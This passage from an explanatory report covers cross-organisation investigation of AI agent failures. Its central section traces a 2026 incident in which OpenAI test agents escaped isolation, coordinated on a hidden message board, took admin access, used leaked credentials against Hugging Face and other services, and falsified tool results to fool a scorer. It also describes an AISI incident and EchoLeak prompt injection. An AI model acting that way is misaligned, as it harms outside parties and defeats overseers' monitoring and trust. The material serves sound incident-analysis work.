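A changed step can also create a situation that would never have arisen. Suppose an investigator starts the replay at 09:30, after the agent has published the price, and edits the agent's history so that the file appears to have listed a cost of $40.00. The history now shows a $40.00 cost, but the shop page still shows a $6.00 price. The agent may notice the contradiction and correct the price, but this would show how it handles contradictions, not what it would have done with a correct file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp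 recommend starting the replay before the error or changing the surroundings to match the edited history.

### Stand-ins for the outside world

The simplest substitute for a real service is a recording of its earlier responses. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. But when Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran tasks on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the recording. With a correct stock file, the pricing agent might look up a competitor's $60.00 lamp, for which the retailer has no recorded response. The software could return an error or the closest recording, and either could change the price.

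Recordings also don't react to what the agent does. If the retailer replays Tuesday with a price of $60.00 but uses the recorded stock level, that level will still fall by 500 lamps at 09:45. A forecasting agent that reads it will still report a surge in demand, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the low price did not contribute to the surge.

Recordings are more reliable for testing a single response. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that records an agent's tool calls and reruns the agent with one kind of fault added to the tools' responses. Across five agent set-ups, pass rates averaged 86 to 100 percent for each kind of fault in running a tool, but 42 to 52 percent for each kind of fault in the data it returned. The retailer could use the same approach to measure how its agent handles a misplaced decimal, without the supplier's help.

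If nobody saved the state, an investigator can try to rebuild it. The AgentGraph tool, from Wu and colleagues, reconstructs prompts from the log and tests how a model responds to altered versions of them. If the log left out part of the original input, the reconstructed prompt will lack it too, and that alone may change the model's response.

A simulated service can respond to calls that nobody recorded. Canale and Soulis's simulated back office can also return to any earlier state, and before each test their software confirms that the simulation reproduces every recorded response exactly. But a simulation includes only the behaviour its developers thought of. The retailer could have a language model play the third firm's purchasing agent, but without that firm's instructions and budget, the model might order 500 lamps at any price or none at all.

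The retailer can partly check a simulation by running it with nothing changed. If 16 of 20 reruns fail on the restored system but only 5 of 20 fail in the simulation, the simulation is missing something important. If the rates match, the simulation is at least realistic for a lamp priced at $6.00. But the retailer wants to know what would have happened at $60.00, and it has no record of that to compare with.

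## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had logged the intruder's actions and OpenAI had logged its agents' actions, but for about a week neither company knew that these were the same events. The investigators had to work out what happened by matching and reading records, because they didn't replay the intrusion.

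### Two investigations of the same intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but doesn't identify the system's operator or model. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the agents used a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

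Hugging Face's log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read the log to rebuild the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters rejected the log because it was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face still couldn't tell from the log whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

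OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research systems. Responders linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.

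OpenAI's responders found the connection while cleaning up. The agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account, both of which appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

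Each match on its own could have had another explanation:

| Found in both investigations | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Two intruders had found the same leaked credentials |
| The hostname of OpenAI's server | OpenAI was a customer, so its servers might appear for ordinary reasons |
| The Organization 1 account | Its login had leaked publicly, so a stranger could have used it too |

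The credentials led OpenAI to conclude only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The other two matches made coincidence much less likely, since a second intruder would have had to use the same storage account and leave OpenAI's hostname behind. All three were unusual strings of text that survived on both sides by chance, like the booksellers' odd prices. Trace context would have linked the two sides more directly, but it works only when both cooperate.

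OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to its own models on 21 July. The agents' transcripts, which record their actions and written reasoning, later provided stronger evidence. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and the transcripts show OpenAI's agents losing their access at that time. Hugging Face had in effect made a change in its own system and produced a visible response in OpenAI's, as profnath did with the other seller when it dropped its price.

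### Why earlier alerts led nowhere

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. The server whose hostname turned up at Hugging Face ran Artifactory, a program from which the agents could download software packages. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a login for it, so the login couldn't identify a particular agent. In May, agents began using the server as an unplanned message board, leaving notes for each other. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

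On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. By late on 4 July, traffic from the agents had brought the server down. An investigation then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, blocked the weakness and removed the shared login from new research jobs. It brought a fresh server online on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests the next day.

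These signals pointed to the behaviour that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not to the intrusion itself, because the agents didn't get into its production systems until 11 July. Responders treated the July outage as a compromise of one server and repaired that server. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or its significance at the time of the outage. The failure in early July was therefore in communication between people at OpenAI, which better logs would not have fixed.

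By 17 July, OpenAI had more evidence. Hugging Face had described a swarm of AI agents, and OpenAI had recent records of its own agents breaking rules together during a hacking test. Responders connected the two only after another alert and a chance find among stored files. OpenAI says the activity on its own systems that set off this alert played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

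On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline that reconstructs about 17,600 actions and groups them into 6,280 clusters. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports the same number of actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

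The count begins before the agents found working Hugging Face credentials for this intrusion on 10 July. Hugging Face already had more than 17,000 events on 16 July, before it knew of OpenAI's involvement, so most of the early material probably came from outside services the agents had used along the way.

OpenAI's records fit this timeline. Traffic on the agents' message board also peaked on 11 July. The records help explain the fall in activity the next day, which someone reading only Hugging Face's log might have attributed to the company's defences. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the intrusion. Something on OpenAI's side probably ended those runs, but the outside investigators who found the pattern couldn't establish what.

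### Joining messages to their writers and readers

Those investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI set the period that METR's report covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

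The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, since agents split each file into many pieces. The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

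The board alone was weak evidence of who had written each message, because agents chose their own names and could use one another's. After one agent did this by accident on 13 July, at least 19 agents began posting digital keys for signing messages.

METR therefore looked for each message in the transcripts. A message appears in the writer's transcript in the action that posted it, and in a reader's transcript as the result of a tool call, followed by the reader's reasoning and next action. Matching the two gives one link of a provenance graph, and what the reader did next gives some idea of whether the message mattered.

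To do this for the whole board, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each stretch of transcript, and score each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues would call this positive listening, but the model scored it from the transcript alone, without comparing it to a run in which the message was missing.

One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents that passed on part of their own work. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 percent.

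METR also tried to separate copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one too. METR believes this agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning describes a problem with the crowded board and refers to the mailbox as something new. Later still, an agent opened a third agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was created, then made its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The board's contents alone would not have shown which agents had copied the idea and which had come up with it independently.

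### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their writers. METR traced 3 of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced 6. OpenAI then ran a larger test with about 300 such messages and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

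If the transcript of the agent that wrote a message is missing, the agent that read the message and acted on it can look like the source of the idea. In its early August draft, METR warned that it might be missing important events, and it was still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

In mid-August OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. METR repeated its test on 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and 6 more to an agent or to a script that an agent had written. In most of those six cases, the transcript had stopped too early or a restart had erased the relevant part. METR couldn't find the writer of the remaining message.

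METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since with one miss in 100, up to about 5 percent of messages could have come from agents outside the set. The test also cannot detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, because both the messages and the transcripts came from a search based on this one board.

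### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those in the time available. METR instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then assumed that the steps between two such moments were equally long. If an agent saw time *t*₁ at step *k*₁ and time *t*₂ at step *k*₂, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

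*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *k*₁)/(*k*₂ − *k*₁).

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. The estimate for step 120 is 14:10. But if one command at step 105 took 25 minutes, step 120 really happened at about 14:27.

METR checked the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for METR. METR's times for ten of them were ones that agents had seen, and these were right to within seconds, while its estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes.

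METR put three important events at Hugging Face at about 09:40 on 10 July, 04:40 on 11 July and 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI's table lists them at 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report, but it used earlier timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, so the two sets of times aren't fully independent.

Errors of this size hardly affect the history of a five-day intrusion, but they matter when deciding which agent acted first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified a record before the agent whose method became popular did, but it says the times may be wrong. When one agent read another's message, the order is certain under Lamport's "happened before" relation.

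### Lost, hidden and falsified records

METR estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts end too early. Others have gaps because the agent's computing environment restarted from an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory and that part of its transcript, but not the messages it had already posted to the board. One agent later came across messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. Its transcript alone couldn't explain how its own earlier output had come back to it.

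Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through other parts of the package server, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the messages that passed through the package server. METR's searches suggest that the outside channels carried a small minority of all messages.

Someone could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained administrator rights on the underlying systems by 19 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed.

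At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain tool results that an agent falsified. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they wanted to deceive it. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed at least one case METR already knew about, and better forgeries would be harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That conflicts with METR's finding unless they used a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. A hash chain would not have exposed results that were already false when they were logged.

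The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. Language models usually miss the decisive error even in Who&When's long logs, which are far shorter. METR says its AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive.

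The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. A second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

### Which causes are established?

OpenAI's best-known figure concerns difficult tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

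(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the agents judged some tasks impossible and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

The 93 percent figure is a correlation. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an unsolvable task keeps running and has more time to find the board. Difficulty could therefore matter mainly because it keeps agents running longer. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. OpenAI set those budgets, so this finding is closer to an experimental result, provided that agents with large and small budgets received similar tasks. A better test would give some agents repaired versions of the unsolvable tasks, keep the budgets the same, and compare how many agents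 in each group joined.

The transcripts add evidence about the agents' reasons. METR found that agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after being given an impossible task by mistake. It also concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had said on 21 July that they were after the solutions. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. So a published paper probably helped cause the intrusion by giving the agents a false belief, and a log of the messages between agents would not have revealed this unless it included their reasoning.

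OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. It searched old training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use. In one training run that contributed to the research model, such behaviour became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases rose sharply.

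The new message board is some evidence that the habit was in the model's weights. Agents were communicating through the fresh server of 6 July by 8 July, even though it didn't contain the old messages. But the agent that started the main board didn't know about an earlier one and seems to have arrived at the idea after hours of trying other things, so the situation alone may have been enough to prompt it. The link with training is another correlation, and testing it would require training a second model without those rewards.

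The reuse of old material is better established. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The route they took required those particular keys, and the records connect the agents that left the keys to the agents that used them. The later agents might still have found another way in without the keys, which only a replay could rule out. The influence passed from one model to another entirely through shared state.

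It is also unclear how many agents joined the attack because of another agent's message. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 percent took part, most of them soon after one agent posted a successful method. Their transcripts often contain the message, a decision to help and then the new activity, which is good evidence of influence. But the agents ran on one or two models and had the same kind of task, so many might have reached the same decision without the message. METR couldn't rerun the agents to test this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which was a sensible precaution.

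After the incident, OpenAI ran one experiment on the test conditions, using a new evaluation it built to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. The experiment changed the software and instructions together, so it can't separate their effects.

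### When one organisation has all the logs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. On the morning of 28 July, monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI ran the agents and held their logs, so it could identify them without another company's help.

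AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. METR couldn't calculate such rates because its transcripts included only agents that had used the board.

However, the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts, files and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Agents would therefore probably start such behaviour unprompted in fewer than nine of 43 runs.

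AISI's advantage came partly from having all the logs and partly from having only 122 runs to examine, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Even with AISI's logs, the behaviour continued for about three days before the alert, and the logs couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI had identified the responsible test from its own records on 27 June but didn't stop it.

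The AISI case is also relevant to OpenAI's explanations. A mistake in the instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe wrongly that their task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require an impossible task. Anthropic's model also left messages for other agents, so doing this doesn't depend on OpenAI's particular training runs, although Anthropic's training may have encouraged something similar.

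### Searching older logs

OpenAI continued to find more activity by its agents after it had identified them. On 28 July, it reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services as part of the same incident, and a few accounts during other tests. The agents used one of the four as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Hugging Face's log could not be expected to show all of this activity, since some of it did not involve Hugging Face.

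OpenAI then searched millions of past runs, including the models' written reasoning, according to its August report. It found that agents had written their first file to the package server on 20 April and their first message on 12 May. They had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, during unrelated research. Investigators knew by then what to search for, which makes the old signals look more obvious than they were.

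OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms this monitoring would have raised across its other research, and a team that receives too many may start to dismiss alerts. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June.

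## Who must keep and share logs when a failure crosses organisations?

Each of the three firms in the lamp case holds records that the others need. The supplier can show where the decimal point moved, the retailer can show what its agent read, and the third firm can show whether its agent would have bought 500 lamps at $60.00. Each firm also has a reason to withhold its records. The supplier's log might prove that the supplier caused the loss, and the retailer's log would reveal the skipped check and weaken any claim against the supplier. The third firm got a bargain and gains nothing by helping to reverse it.

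Even a firm that did nothing wrong might refuse to share its logs. The stock file contains the supplier's unit costs for 3,000 products, and the purchasing agent's instructions may reveal how much the third firm is willing to pay. A court can order firms to hand over their records, but a lawsuit may begin long after the firms have deleted them.

### What investigators would ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, whether or not it thinks anything like a human. In the lamp case, software that lets the agent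 publish unchecked prices is a system factor, the wrong stock file is contextual, and skipping the check is a cognitive error.

Ezell and colleagues then list the information needed to test each possible cause. They recommend putting some of it in every incident report and keeping the more sensitive material for investigators who ask. For the pricing agent, that would mean:

| Information | Who probably holds it | In the report | Kept for investigators |
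|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Retailer, and its model provider for a limited time | Redacted extracts | All inputs, outputs and reasoning |
| Details of the model and software | Retailer and model provider | Exact versions, temperature, seed | Training methods, change logs, access for reruns |
| Details of the tools | Retailer, supplier and shop software company | What each tool does and who can use it | What it returned, its errors, its state before and after |

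The framework covers one agent at a time. The stock file is part of the pricing agent's context but also the output of the supplier's agent, so investigators would have to repeat the process at the supplier and then at the third firm.

Public information is rarely this detailed. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures need different fixes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages.

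Many records also disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that firms extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that can spend money or help with financial decisions.

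### Identifiers for agents

An investigator has to know who holds the records before asking for them. If ten unknown agents had copied the $6.00 price into other websites, the retailer would not know whom to contact. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session or one run of an agent), much as each aircraft has a tail number. Each instance needs its own ID because an attacker might hijack one run of the pricing agent but not the next.

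The ID contains a unique string and can include or link to details such as the operator's name, safety certificates and earlier incidents. It can also link an agent to any agents it started. If the pricing agent started a helper to look up competitors' prices, the helper's ID could link back to the pricing agent.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to selected outputs, such as purchases, that link them to the agent's user, developer and operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats these identifiers as part of a wider set of shared systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. A shop could use an identifier to block one harmful agent without blocking every agent from the same company.

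To join their records, two firms need an identifier that means the same thing to both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Thousands of retailers could use a local name such as "Pricing agent 3.2". If the supplier's log contained a global identifier for the agent that downloaded its file, the retailer could match that identifier to the local name in its own log. Trace context identifies a task but not who runs it.

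An ID must also be hard to fake. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in another organisation's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and a secure link between the ID and the agent's output can defend against these attacks, but the recipient still has to trust whoever issued the ID.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That seems sensible for an untested system, but people who want to avoid being traced can leave the ID off. Even a genuine ID shows only who ran the purchasing agent, not what it read or why it bought the lamps.

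### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
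| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers of AI components | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

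The high-risk categories include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. Lamp pricing isn't among them, so Articles 12, 19, 25, 26 and 73 would not require any of the three firms to log or report anything.

They would apply if the retailer bought an agent from a software company to screen job applicants. The software company would be the provider and the retailer the deployer. Article 12 would require the agent to log events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help both firms monitor it in use. It doesn't explicitly require the log to contain the full text the model read. It lists particular entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These entries are the start and end of each use, the database searched,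 the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. Each firm's duty also covers only the logs it controls. If the screening agent runs on a rented model, some of the most useful records may belong to a third company.

Article 25 comes closest to a duty to share. The software company and the supplier of its model have to agree in writing on the information and access that the software company needs to meet its obligations. Their contract could require shared identifiers. But the article covers only suppliers whose products go into the system, so it wouldn't cover the owner of a website that the screening agent read. It also exempts most free, open-source components and protects trade secrets.

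A serious incident under Article 73 is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to

- death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before it informs the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, so it would be safer to run any counterfactual replay on a copy.

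These logging duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the screening agent, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

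Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so postponing Chapter III doesn't in itself change Article 73's original date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

None of these articles requires firms to make their logs joinable, for example through a shared identifier, trace context or synchronised clocks. An authority that asked the software company and the retailer for their logs separately might then have to match the entries by hand, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did with leaked credentials.

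### Standards for logs and agent identity

Technical standards could add some of the detail that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logs (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

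A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft is meant to support compliance with the AI Act. It covers how to choose which events to log, including changes inside the system (such as in its data or performance) and outside it (such as in its users or surroundings). A common format would make two firms' logs easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself show which entries correspond.

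In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, outlines a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would be run by NIST's cybersecurity centre, which builds example systems from commercial products. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and on non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party can't plausibly deny an action.

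NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo scheduled a talk on the next steps for 10 November (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). A concept paper imposes no duties, so this work is further from binding rules than the European standards.

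### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets have tried compulsory records that can be linked together. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Staff at the two federal market regulators took nearly five months, until 30 September, to publish their full account of this "flash crash".

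Their report described a feedback loop. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

Regulators at the time had many separate records but no easy way to combine them. For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked brokers for trading data on forms called blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) notes that these covered only completed trades, not changed or cancelled orders. Other systems covered particular markets. Merging data from these sources was slow and prone to error,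 partly because the records often had no identifying fields in common.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers US shares and listed options. It took until July 2024 to implement fully. Firms report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order, and a central database links the reports in what the SEC calls a daisy chain. A simplified example:

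```
Broker A    receives order A17, sends it to broker B as R5
Broker B    receives R5 as order B42, sends it to the exchange as R9
Exchange    receives R9, carries out the trade
```

The database uses R5 and R9 to join the three reports, then gives the whole chain one identifier. Broker A never has to see broker B's records. In the lamp case, a neutral body could similarly join the three firms' reports without showing the supplier's costs to the third firm.

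The chain also orders events without relying on clocks, as Lamport's "happened before" relation does. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that new rules would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two such clocks could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and trading programs can respond much faster than that.

### Cost and privacy

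In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the budget for 2026, after cuts, was about $156 million. Much of the increase came from extra trading. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, while the system processed 154 trillion events in 2024. At the original 2025 budget, that volume would cost

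$248 million ÷ 154 trillion ≈ $1.60 per million events.

The disputes are therefore as much about who pays as about what each record costs. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, partly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further savings in March, including shorter data retention.

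Privacy has been just as contentious. The original plan for the CAT included investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. *Government in the Dark*, from the securities industry association SIFMA, describes concern about a government-mandated system that collects personal information on all investors, whether or not they have broken any rules. Opponents have also challenged the CAT's legality in court.

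The SEC removed the personal details in stages between 2020 and January 2026. Regulators can still link one customer's trades through a coded identifier, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name, which slows some investigations.

The SEC may take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In August 2026 its chairman, Atkins (2026), wrote in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that the system's costs, governance and funding still needed reform. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that on 20 November the SEC proposed repealing the rule that created the CAT. Under the proposal, the SEC would run the system with money from Congress, and firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

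### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The SEC has legal power over every US exchange and broker that handles these orders, but no single regulator has authority over a supplier, a retailer and a bargain hunter that may be in three countries. Orders are also much simpler than agents' inputs. An order has a price, a quantity and a sender, and broker B's copy clearly comes from broker A's. But the pricing agent based its $6.00 price on a long text, and any line in it might have affected the price.

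The CAT can't follow influence that passes through public prices either. It links an order to its later versions, but when one trading program sells because another has pushed the price down, no shared identifier connects the two orders. Bordeebook's price rises would have been just as hard to link to profnath's. The CAT also leaves out futures, so it would not have contained the fund manager's sales in 2010.

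Complete trading records alone would still not have explained the crash. Investigators also needed the selling program's settings. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but experts still disagree about how much his orders contributed. Settling that would require knowing how other traders would have behaved without his orders.

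### Causing a loss and being liable for it

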